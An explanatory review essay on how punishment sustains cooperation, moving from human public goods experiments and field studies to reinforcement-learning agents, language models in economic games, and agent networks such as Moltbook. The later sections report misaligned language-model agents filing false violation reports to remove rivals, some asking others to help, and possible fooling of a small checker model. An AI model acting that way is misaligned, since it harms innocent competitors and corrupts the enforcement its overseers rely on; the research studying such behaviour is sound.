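The effect of punishment also varied widely around these averages, depending on the setting. In the second wave, punishment reduced efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. In the first wave, where the researchers grouped similar settings to get more reliable estimates, the effect ranged from a 44% reduction in efficiency to a 43% improvement.

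The true range is probably narrower. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation between settings reflected real differences in the effect of punishment, and the rest was chance. The highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates are extreme partly by luck. But the real differences were large enough to predict. A statistical model trained on the first wave explained 53% of the variation in how well groups with punishment did in the second. None of the 53 academics and 500 other people who tried to make the same predictions did better than the model.

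### What made punishment pay

To find out which features mattered most, the researchers scrambled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on how well groups with punishment did |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Positive |
| Money starts in the shared pot, and players choose what to withdraw | 18% | Positive if they can withdraw part of it, negative if they must withdraw all or nothing |
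| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Positive only if players can chat |
| Players can reward one another | 4.6% | Positive |
| Damage done per coin spent on punishment | About zero | None that the model could use |

Chat mattered about three times as much as any other feature. The model controlled for how well groups did in the same setting without punishment, so this is not simply because people who talk cooperate more. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players may use chat to agree on what everyone should contribute and who deserves a fine. Five fishers who have discussed the limit and the penalty for breaking it are less likely to fine a neighbour twice or to take a fine as a personal attack. The experiment does not show which of these uses of chat matters most.

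The result for longer games helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. More rounds give a group time to recover what it lost in early fines, but groups apparently recover only if members can talk. Without talk, they may never agree on a standard and keep punishing one another. Longer games also helped less when players could see each other's earnings. Perhaps people get discouraged when they see free riders earning more than they do, or hesitate to punish when the target can see who did it.

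The damage done per coin made no difference, which is surprising because many experimenters have carefully varied it. If people care only about money, a penalty too small to cancel the gain from free riding should fail. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have failed to detect a real effect. Or players may treat a fine mainly as a sign of disapproval, which even a small fine can convey.

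All participants came from two online platforms, so the experiment does not capture the differences between societies that Herrmann and colleagues found. A feature that makes punishment beneficial in one population might not do so where people often punish contributors.

### Whether the laboratory resembles life

The games also leave out much of what happens between neighbours. Abdullah Almaatouq, a researcher on the 360-condition experiment, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) of a "large gap" between such games and settings like vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run experiments in the setting they care about.

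The philosopher Francesco Guala made a more specific criticism in 2012. He accepted a narrow reading of the punishment experiments, on which they measure people's willingness to punish under controlled conditions. But he thought that anthropology and history counted against a wide reading, on which the experiments also explain how people keep up cooperation outside the laboratory. In the small societies that anthropologists had described, he found little sign of individuals punishing free riders when doing so left them worse off. Communities that managed shared resources had usually developed institutions that kept the burden of enforcement low.

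Fehr and Gächter themselves mention two real cases that illustrate the difference. During the American fuel shortage of 1979, drivers got into fist fights with people who jumped the queue at petrol stations, and somebody shot one queue-jumper dead. This is individual punishment of strangers, as in the reshuffled groups, but it is far more dangerous than assigning points on a computer. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs, and left them to sing alone in chapel. This did the strike-breakers a lot of harm, but no neighbour had to give up much to take part, which is closer to what Guala had in mind.

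Gächter replied to Guala that punishment should be rare wherever it works. If everybody on a lake expects a catch of sixteen to lead to a cut net, nobody takes sixteen, and an anthropologist sees no cut nets. The Zurich experiment supports him to some extent, since contributions rose at the mere prospect of punishment. But an anthropologist would also see no cut nets on a lake where the fishers were too afraid of one another to enforce anything, or where gossip was enough to enforce the limit. To tell these lakes apart, someone has to observe what happens after a fisher breaks the rule.

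Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied the Turkana, herders in Kenya whose warriors raid other groups for cattle without any central command. They reported in 2011 that men who deserted a raid or behaved like cowards could face a beating or a fine. This shows that physical punishment can support cooperation outside the laboratory, even when it is risky for the punishers. But the offender's age-mates imposed the penalty together, after the community had discussed the case, so no one bore the risk alone. The study counts against Guala's claim that such punishment is unimportant, but supports his view that communities find ways to reduce the risk to each punisher.

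### Confrontation and gossip in daily life

In a field experiment, Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach (2014) had actors break a norm in front of strangers in public. Some bystanders confronted the violator. In some versions, bystanders could instead refuse to help when the violator needed it, and some did. Fewer people confronted the violator in those versions. Other strangers did not reward people who had spoken up.

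In a follow-up two years later, the same researchers varied how serious the violation was. Bystanders were no more likely to confront the violator or withhold help when the violation was serious than when it was minor, but they worried more about retaliation. In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, players punished more heavily the less someone had given. The difference matters for deterrence because if a fisher who takes forty fish faces no more reproach than one who takes eleven, the reproach does little to stop the larger catch.

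In a study by Catherine Molho and colleagues (2020), 257 participants reported 1,507 norm violations they came across in daily life and how they had responded. They mostly knew the violators. People with more power, and those who valued the violator more, were more likely to confront the violator and less likely to gossip. Victims were also more likely to confront the violator, and people were more likely to gossip about severe violations.

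This pattern makes sense if people weigh the chance of changing someone's behaviour against the risk of retaliation. A neighbour who depends on the fifth fisher's goodwill will probably complain to the boatbuilder rather than to the fisher, and the worse the offence, the more reason the neighbour has to be careful. Public goods games with anonymous fines remove the risk of retaliation, so they probably overstate how readily people punish directly. Most of these games also leave out gossip and exclusion, so they understate how many other ways people can respond.

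The diaries rely on people's own accounts, and people may remember being braver than they were. More importantly, the diaries and the staged violations record what people did to violators, but not whether violations then became less common or the community ended up better off, so they can't show whether punishment restored cooperation. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar communities with different opportunities to punish, and follow them long enough to count both the fish left in the lake and the cut nets.

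## Norm enforcement among artificial agents

Researchers can rerun the same group of artificial agents with different ways to punish, whereas following villages for years is slow and expensive. How much these experiments reveal about enforcement depends on why the agents punish. They may punish because a programmer wrote a rule for it, because they were rewarded for it in training, or because they were prompted to. A language model may also be repeating what it learned from text about people who punish.

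### Learning to punish from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to study why human groups have so many rules that seem pointless, such as rules about hair or clothing. The agents forage for berries, some of which are poisonous. The poison takes effect only after a delay, so agents have trouble connecting its effects with the berries that caused them. A taboo on eating the poisonous berries helps, because other agents punish those that break it.

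The researchers then added a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents that obeyed it gave up good food, yet groups with both taboos learned to enforce and obey taboos faster and more reliably than groups with only the first, because they got more practice. Suppose somebody on the lake breaks the catch limit once a month and a rule against whistling in boats once a week. A newcomer then gets about five chances a month to learn how to confront people, instead of one.

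In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning. Agents that have already mastered enforcement presumably gain little from a silly rule and still go without the berries it forbids. The result may help explain why pointless rules survive among people, but people also have other ways to learn to object.

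Koster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents work out the norm too. In one of their two games, berries came in three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so everyone could eat more if they all planted the same one. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, the other half got twice as much from green, and none preferred blue. Planting also took time away from eating. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and tended to turn grey when it ate, which made free riders easy to spot. Agents could zap each other with a beam that froze the target for a while, and a target hit again soon afterwards lost 10 points.

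Each agent had a neural network that learned from a public record of all zaps to predict whether the group would punish somebody in a given situation. The agent earned a bonus for zapping when the predicted chance of punishment was at least 50%, and lost points for zapping when it was lower. In most of the experiments, the loss was twice the bonus.

Agents with the network and bonus settled on one colour more often than agents without them, and earned more even after subtracting their losses from being zapped. Both kinds of agent zapped each other about equally often, so the improvement came from whom they zapped. But if a group happened to plant blue early on and punish free riders, its members learned to enforce blue, even though none of them liked it best. Boyd and Richerson had proved that punishment can sustain almost any norm, and here chance events in early learning produced a bad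 one.

When Vinitsky and colleagues let the agents keep updating their predictions, earnings in the second game, which involved cleaning up pollution, rose sharply and then fell. This may be because a successful norm leaves few violations to learn from, so the network loses its ability to recognize them. The researchers could not establish the cause, but the pattern resembles the slow collapse of Axelrod's metanorm once defections became rare. Freezing the network prevented the decline, but the agents could then no longer learn about a change in the norm.

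The agents learned which behaviour to punish, but the researchers supplied the motive by giving them a bonus for punishing it. Agents got the bonus for the zap itself, whatever its result, so they would have had the same reason to zap offenders if zapping never changed anyone's behaviour. An agent that zaps is therefore more like the victim who shouts because she is hurt than like a neighbour defending the limit. The zapping did put pressure on agents to conform, though none of them needed to intend this.

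### Language models in public goods games

The agents in those two studies started with no information about norms. Later researchers have often used language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about norms and can generate reasons for their actions.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed penalties and rewards and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within each group. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target one. The prompts explained the rules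 without suggesting a goal or a norm.

The table compares the models with people in the experiment that the game was based on. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A free rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per 100 rewards | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
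| People | 18.3 | – | 166 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 6 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 8 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 60 | 39.8 |

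The reasoning models contributed less on average, and most agents running o1-mini and o1-preview were free riders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not automatically bring more cooperation. That seems right, but o3-mini's contributions rose as it reasoned more, which is evidence against the stronger claim that reasoning itself causes free riding. All the reasoning models also came from one company and are now old.

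Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite. GPT-4o never punished. Favoring rewards kept earnings higher. If everyone joins the group with sanctions and nobody punishes, average earnings are 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution, because rewards only move tokens between players. For GPT-4o, that gives 48.2 tokens, almost exactly what it earned. For o3-mini at medium effort, it gives 46.6, but the agents earned 41.5, so punishment destroyed about 5 of the 6.6 tokens that their contributions had produced.

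In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play the ten-round game that Herrmann and colleagues had run with students, and found that punishment did not raise contributions.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
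| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

By Teo's figures, punishment raises people's final contribution by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. Comparing the models with people somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because people had more room to improve. The 7-billion model already contributed 15.6 tokens without punishment and could have added at most 4.4. Still, with punishment, contributions fell at every model size.

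One likely reason is that these models hardly adjusted to what happened in the game, and agents that don't respond to events are hard to deter. Without punishment, people's contributions usually decline as they see others free ride, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The contribution prompts that Teo published also do not mention penalties. If the agents saw nothing else when they decided how much to give, they could not have anticipated a penalty, and in Zurich the threat alone had accounted for much of punishment's effect.

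The antisocial punishment does not appear to be revenge. Agents that had received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next, and the 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models punished high contributors from the first round, before anyone had given them a reason to retaliate. Teo treats the choice of targets as a secondary finding because it changed with model size and prompt wording. The program that read the agents' answers also recorded no punishment whenever it could not interpret an answer.

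The prompt can determine whether a model punishes at all. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, had GPT-4o agents watch a player keep all of a $10 sum. Each agent could then give up $2 to take $6 from that player. At first, every agent did so. Some declined once the researchers gave them different personal backgrounds and asked them to describe their approach to fairness. Fewer agents punished when they knew their choice would stay private, though many still did.

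Cross and colleagues see signs of both a concern for reputation and a moral motive. If they are right, the agents acted partly on what others would learn about them, which Vinitsky's agents did not do. But GPT-4o may well have been trained on descriptions of Jillian Jordan and colleagues' human experiment, which this one copied, and reproduced what people are supposed to do in it.

### Metanorms and changes in behaviour

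In 2024, Horiguchi and colleagues had language-model agents play a version of Axelrod's metanorms game in ordinary language, and metanorms emerged from the agents' conversations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such agents develop norms spontaneously. But the models' training text presumably included discussions of Axelrod's game, so it is hard to tell how spontaneous the metanorms were. It is also easier for an agent to say that shirkers deserve punishment than to give something up to punish them.

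Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to make remembered strategies less useful by not telling agents how their actions led to payoffs. The agents drew on a shared, renewable resource and had to learn from experience how much they could safely take. In each round, they proposed norms in their own words and voted on them, and every agent then received the winning text. Any agent could give up some of its wealth to punish another, and decided for itself whether the other had done wrong.

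Some models sustained cooperation much better than others. The researchers designed the vote and the option to punish, but the agents supplied the norm and judged who had broken it. Their punishments are closer to normative sanctions than zapping for a bonus is, because an agent can refer to a norm that both it and its target have read. To show that the punisher wants the target to accept the norm, researchers would also have to give the punisher a choice like the one Molnar and colleagues gave people, between a harsher penalty and a milder one with an explanation.

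Anagnou and Salge warned that a sanctioned model might apologise without changing its behaviour. Teo's experiment rightly counted tokens and ignored promises, and it found no improvement. But the agents had no chance to apologise, so the experiment could not compare their words with their actions. A direct test would criticise and penalise some agents, and give others the same criticism without a penalty. It would record their replies and then follow their behaviour for several rounds, including some in which they had been told that nobody could punish them. If both groups apologised equally but only the penalised agents changed their behaviour, the change could be attributed to the penalty rather than the criticism.

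### False reports against competitors

An agent can also use enforcement against others that have done nothing wrong. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies this in three simulated environments where language-model agents compete for fifteen rounds and can report one another for violations.

| Environment | What each agent does | What it earns | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
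| Marketing | Writes a post to promote a product | The number of simulated users who like its post best | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Answers the same request as a rival | 1 point if more simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | The number of fish it takes | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

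Half of the agents in each group were misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways their designers would not want. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt made agents misaligned by training them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and trained the good agents on sound advice and secure code for comparison. In other runs, they used prompts that ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to use reports against rivals.

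Under the first enforcement rule, the platform removed any agent that was reported, and that agent earned nothing more. With the trained agents, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot environments, because the misaligned agents filed many false reports. One explained that it would report another agent because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the fishing environment, agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt reported one another so freely that the game collapsed within three rounds.

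Every agent's instructions included a duty to report violations, so the good agents' accurate reports are weak evidence that they intended to defend norms. The trained agents' false reports are better evidence of intention, because neither their instructions nor their training data mentioned reporting rivals, and some of them described the advantage they hoped to gain. They apparently used enforcement to get rid of a competitor. An observer who counted only reports and removals would have concluded that the community enforced its norms vigorously.

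However, the agents may not have calculated carefully how much they gained from false reports. In the marketing environment, 64 simulated users vote. With 16 agents, each gets 4 votes on average, and removing one raises the average to 4.27. With 64 agents, removing one raises it from 1 to only 1.02. Yet misaligned agents filed false reports at about the same rate in large groups as in small ones. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the models may have lacked the sophistication to adjust, or that false reporting is beneficial whenever it is possible.

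### Why reports about fishing were mostly accurate

The trained misaligned agents behaved differently in the fishing environment, where most of their reports were true. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. Honest and dishonest marketers both compete for users, so a misaligned agent gains by removing either. But a fisher who takes too much threatens everyone's future catch, including the misaligned agent's.

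The lake's numbers partly support this. The lake could hold 3,000 fish, and the stock grew fastest, by 225 a round, when 1,500 were left after the catch. Sixteen fishers could therefore take about 14 each indefinitely. Removing a fisher who takes 100 saves 100 fish a round, compared with 14 for removing one who takes 14. A selfish agent gains about seven times as much by reporting the violator, but it would still gain by reporting the other fisher too.

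The difference may therefore also depend on the evidence available. Every fisher could see exactly how much the others had caught, while deciding whether an advertisement is deceptive takes judgement. A higher rate of violations could also make random accusations accurate, but this would not explain the contrast with the chatbots, because the model that judged violations flagged about 55% in a sample of agents from each environment.

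Ye and Steinhardt compared that judge with a more capable model and found that the judge missed between 20% and 24% of the violators the more capable model identified.

| Environment | Violators the judge missed | Agents it cleared that the better model considered violators |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 24% | 13% |
| Chatbots | 20% | 28% |
| Fishing | 24% | 37% |

Some reports that counted as false may therefore have been true. This matters least in marketing, where few of the cleared agents were violators and some agents wrote that they wanted to remove rivals.

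### A reliability score for informants

One remedy for false reports is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model for this, because a larger one would be too expensive on a busy platform. Checking helped, but an agent whose false report was rejected could file another in the next round. A stricter rule removed any agent whose report the checker rejected. This deterred agents from lying, but it also removed good agents for honest mistakes.

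Their preferred rule keeps a reliability score for each agent and works as follows:

1. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score.
2. Once the suspicion score reaches 2/3, the checker compares the target's last three rounds of actions with the norms.
3. If the checker finds a clear violation, the platform removes the target.
4. The platform then updates the reliability of every agent whose report contributed to the check, and resets the suspicion score to zero.

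Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the checker has confirmed and f the number it has rejected. In the simpler version of the rule, reliability is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, which is just high enough for one report from it to trigger a check. The weakness is that an agent can file false reports indefinitely if it files two true ones for each false one, because its score keeps returning to 2/3.

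The improved version counts the first rejected report three times, the second six times and the third nine times:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

| Rejected reports | Reliability, simple version | Reliability, escalating version | Confirmed reports needed to return to 2/3, simple version | The same, escalating version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
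| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

An agent that files 100 reports can keep its score at 2/3 with up to 33 false ones under the simple version, but only 5 under the escalating version. The penalty reduces a false reporter's influence but not its earnings. The platform removes a false reporter only if somebody else reports it for a violation and the checker agrees.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each rule had removed as the game went on. From these shares they calculated a score, where random removal scores 1 and higher is better. The table gives results for the trained misaligned agents and the lowest score across all twelve combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent.

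| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove reporters whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score, simple version | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score, escalating version | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

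No rule was best everywhere, but the escalating version came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best rule caught the same share of violators as the first rule while removing half the share of compliant agents. Removing failed reporters worked very well against agents prompted to abuse the system, because they lied constantly and were soon caught. It did worse than chance against the trained agents in the chatbot environment, where a real platform's operators would be least likely to know what they were facing.

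The exact figures are noisy. When the researchers varied the escalating formula's multiplier, originally three, from one to seven, the scores in one combination were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, which is hard to explain except by chance. But a multiplier of one was never the best, which gives some support to weighting rejected reports more heavily.

In a longer game, honest agents could also lose their influence. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under the escalating version, reliability eventually falls to zero for any agent with a constant share of rejected reports, however small. They count this as a strength, but it also happens to honest agents when the checker is imperfect. If the checker wrongly rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reliability is still 0.67 after 20 reports, but 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. The agents that report most often would lose their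 influence first. This hardly matters over fifteen rounds, but a permanent platform would need some way to stop counting old errors.

Agents could also conspire. Two agents that have each had one report rejected have a reliability of 1/3, so together they can still trigger a check of anyone they choose. The check protects an innocent target only if the checker is right, and an opponent might learn to fool such a small model. Ye and Steinhardt mention attacks on the checker as a limitation, and their mathematical analysis leaves out coordinated reporting. In rare cases, their misaligned agents asked others to help report a competitor.

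The system also depends on a central authority. The agents monitor one another, but a platform they do not control keeps the scores, runs the checks and removes violators. This is closer to a village whose council acts on tips than to the five fishers, and it cannot show whether agents would keep honest records of one another without the platform.

### Warnings on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, where they post, comment and vote while people are only supposed to watch. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to see how agents responded when other agents told them what to do. Following a stranger's instructions can be dangerous for an agent with access to its owner's files.

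Manik and Wang classified posts and comments using lists of keywords. They counted a post as containing instructions if it included a word or phrase such as "run", "use", "should" or "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Posts with instructions drew a larger share of such warnings than other posts and slightly less approval. Insults were rare in response to both kinds of post. They do not report the size of the difference or a statistical test in the paper's text.

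Keyword matching is transparent and quick, but it ignores meaning. It counts "You should see this sunset" as an instruction and "That isn't risky at all" as a warning. If such errors were equally common everywhere, they would make a real difference harder to detect. A worse problem is that a post's topic may affect matches on both lists. Posts about software probably contain more words like "run" and "use", and any discussion of software is likely to mention what is unsafe. The same pattern could then appear even if no agent had objected to an instruction.

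*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a clearer kind of violation. In February 2026, automated posts for trading a digital token flooded Moltbook, making up 96% of all posts on one day. Each contained the same machine-readable code, so the researchers could identify them without interpreting their meaning. They then used a language model to sort 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities unrelated to such tokens, and found that 305 (34%) were complaints.

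The flood reached 47 of these communities. Members discussed it in 30 and complained about it in 21. They also complained in 30 of the 60 communities that discussed the flood but had not experienced it. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that agents enforce norms across communities. The complaints are better evidence than a list of warning words because they concerned identifiable conduct. But a complaint about a cluttered feed may express annoyance without appealing to any norm.

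The complaints may also not have come from the agents themselves. Manik and Wang state that autonomous agents wrote everything in their data, but did not test this. People set up agents on Moltbook to act for them, and can give them instructions that outsiders never see. Feng and colleagues compared what agents wrote with the public descriptions of their personalities. Only 6% of posts and 11% of comments matched the description clearly better than a random pairing would. Owners therefore seem to have had little influence through those descriptions, but they could still have steered their agents privately. They probably did so with the token posts, because hundreds of thousands of identically formatted messages appeared in a day, and it is more likely that owners wanted tokens than that the agents all had the same idea.

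A warning on Moltbook could come from an owner's instruction, a habit the model acquired in training, or something the agent worked out in the conversation. Researchers could distinguish these causes by running their own agents on such a network with known instructions, and removing any mention of safety from half the agents' instructions. They could also check whether agents post fewer instructions after receiving a warning, which neither analysis of objections did. Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to post more after their most popular post, especially if they had many upvotes overall. Approval may therefore change what agents do, although popular agents might have become more active anyway.
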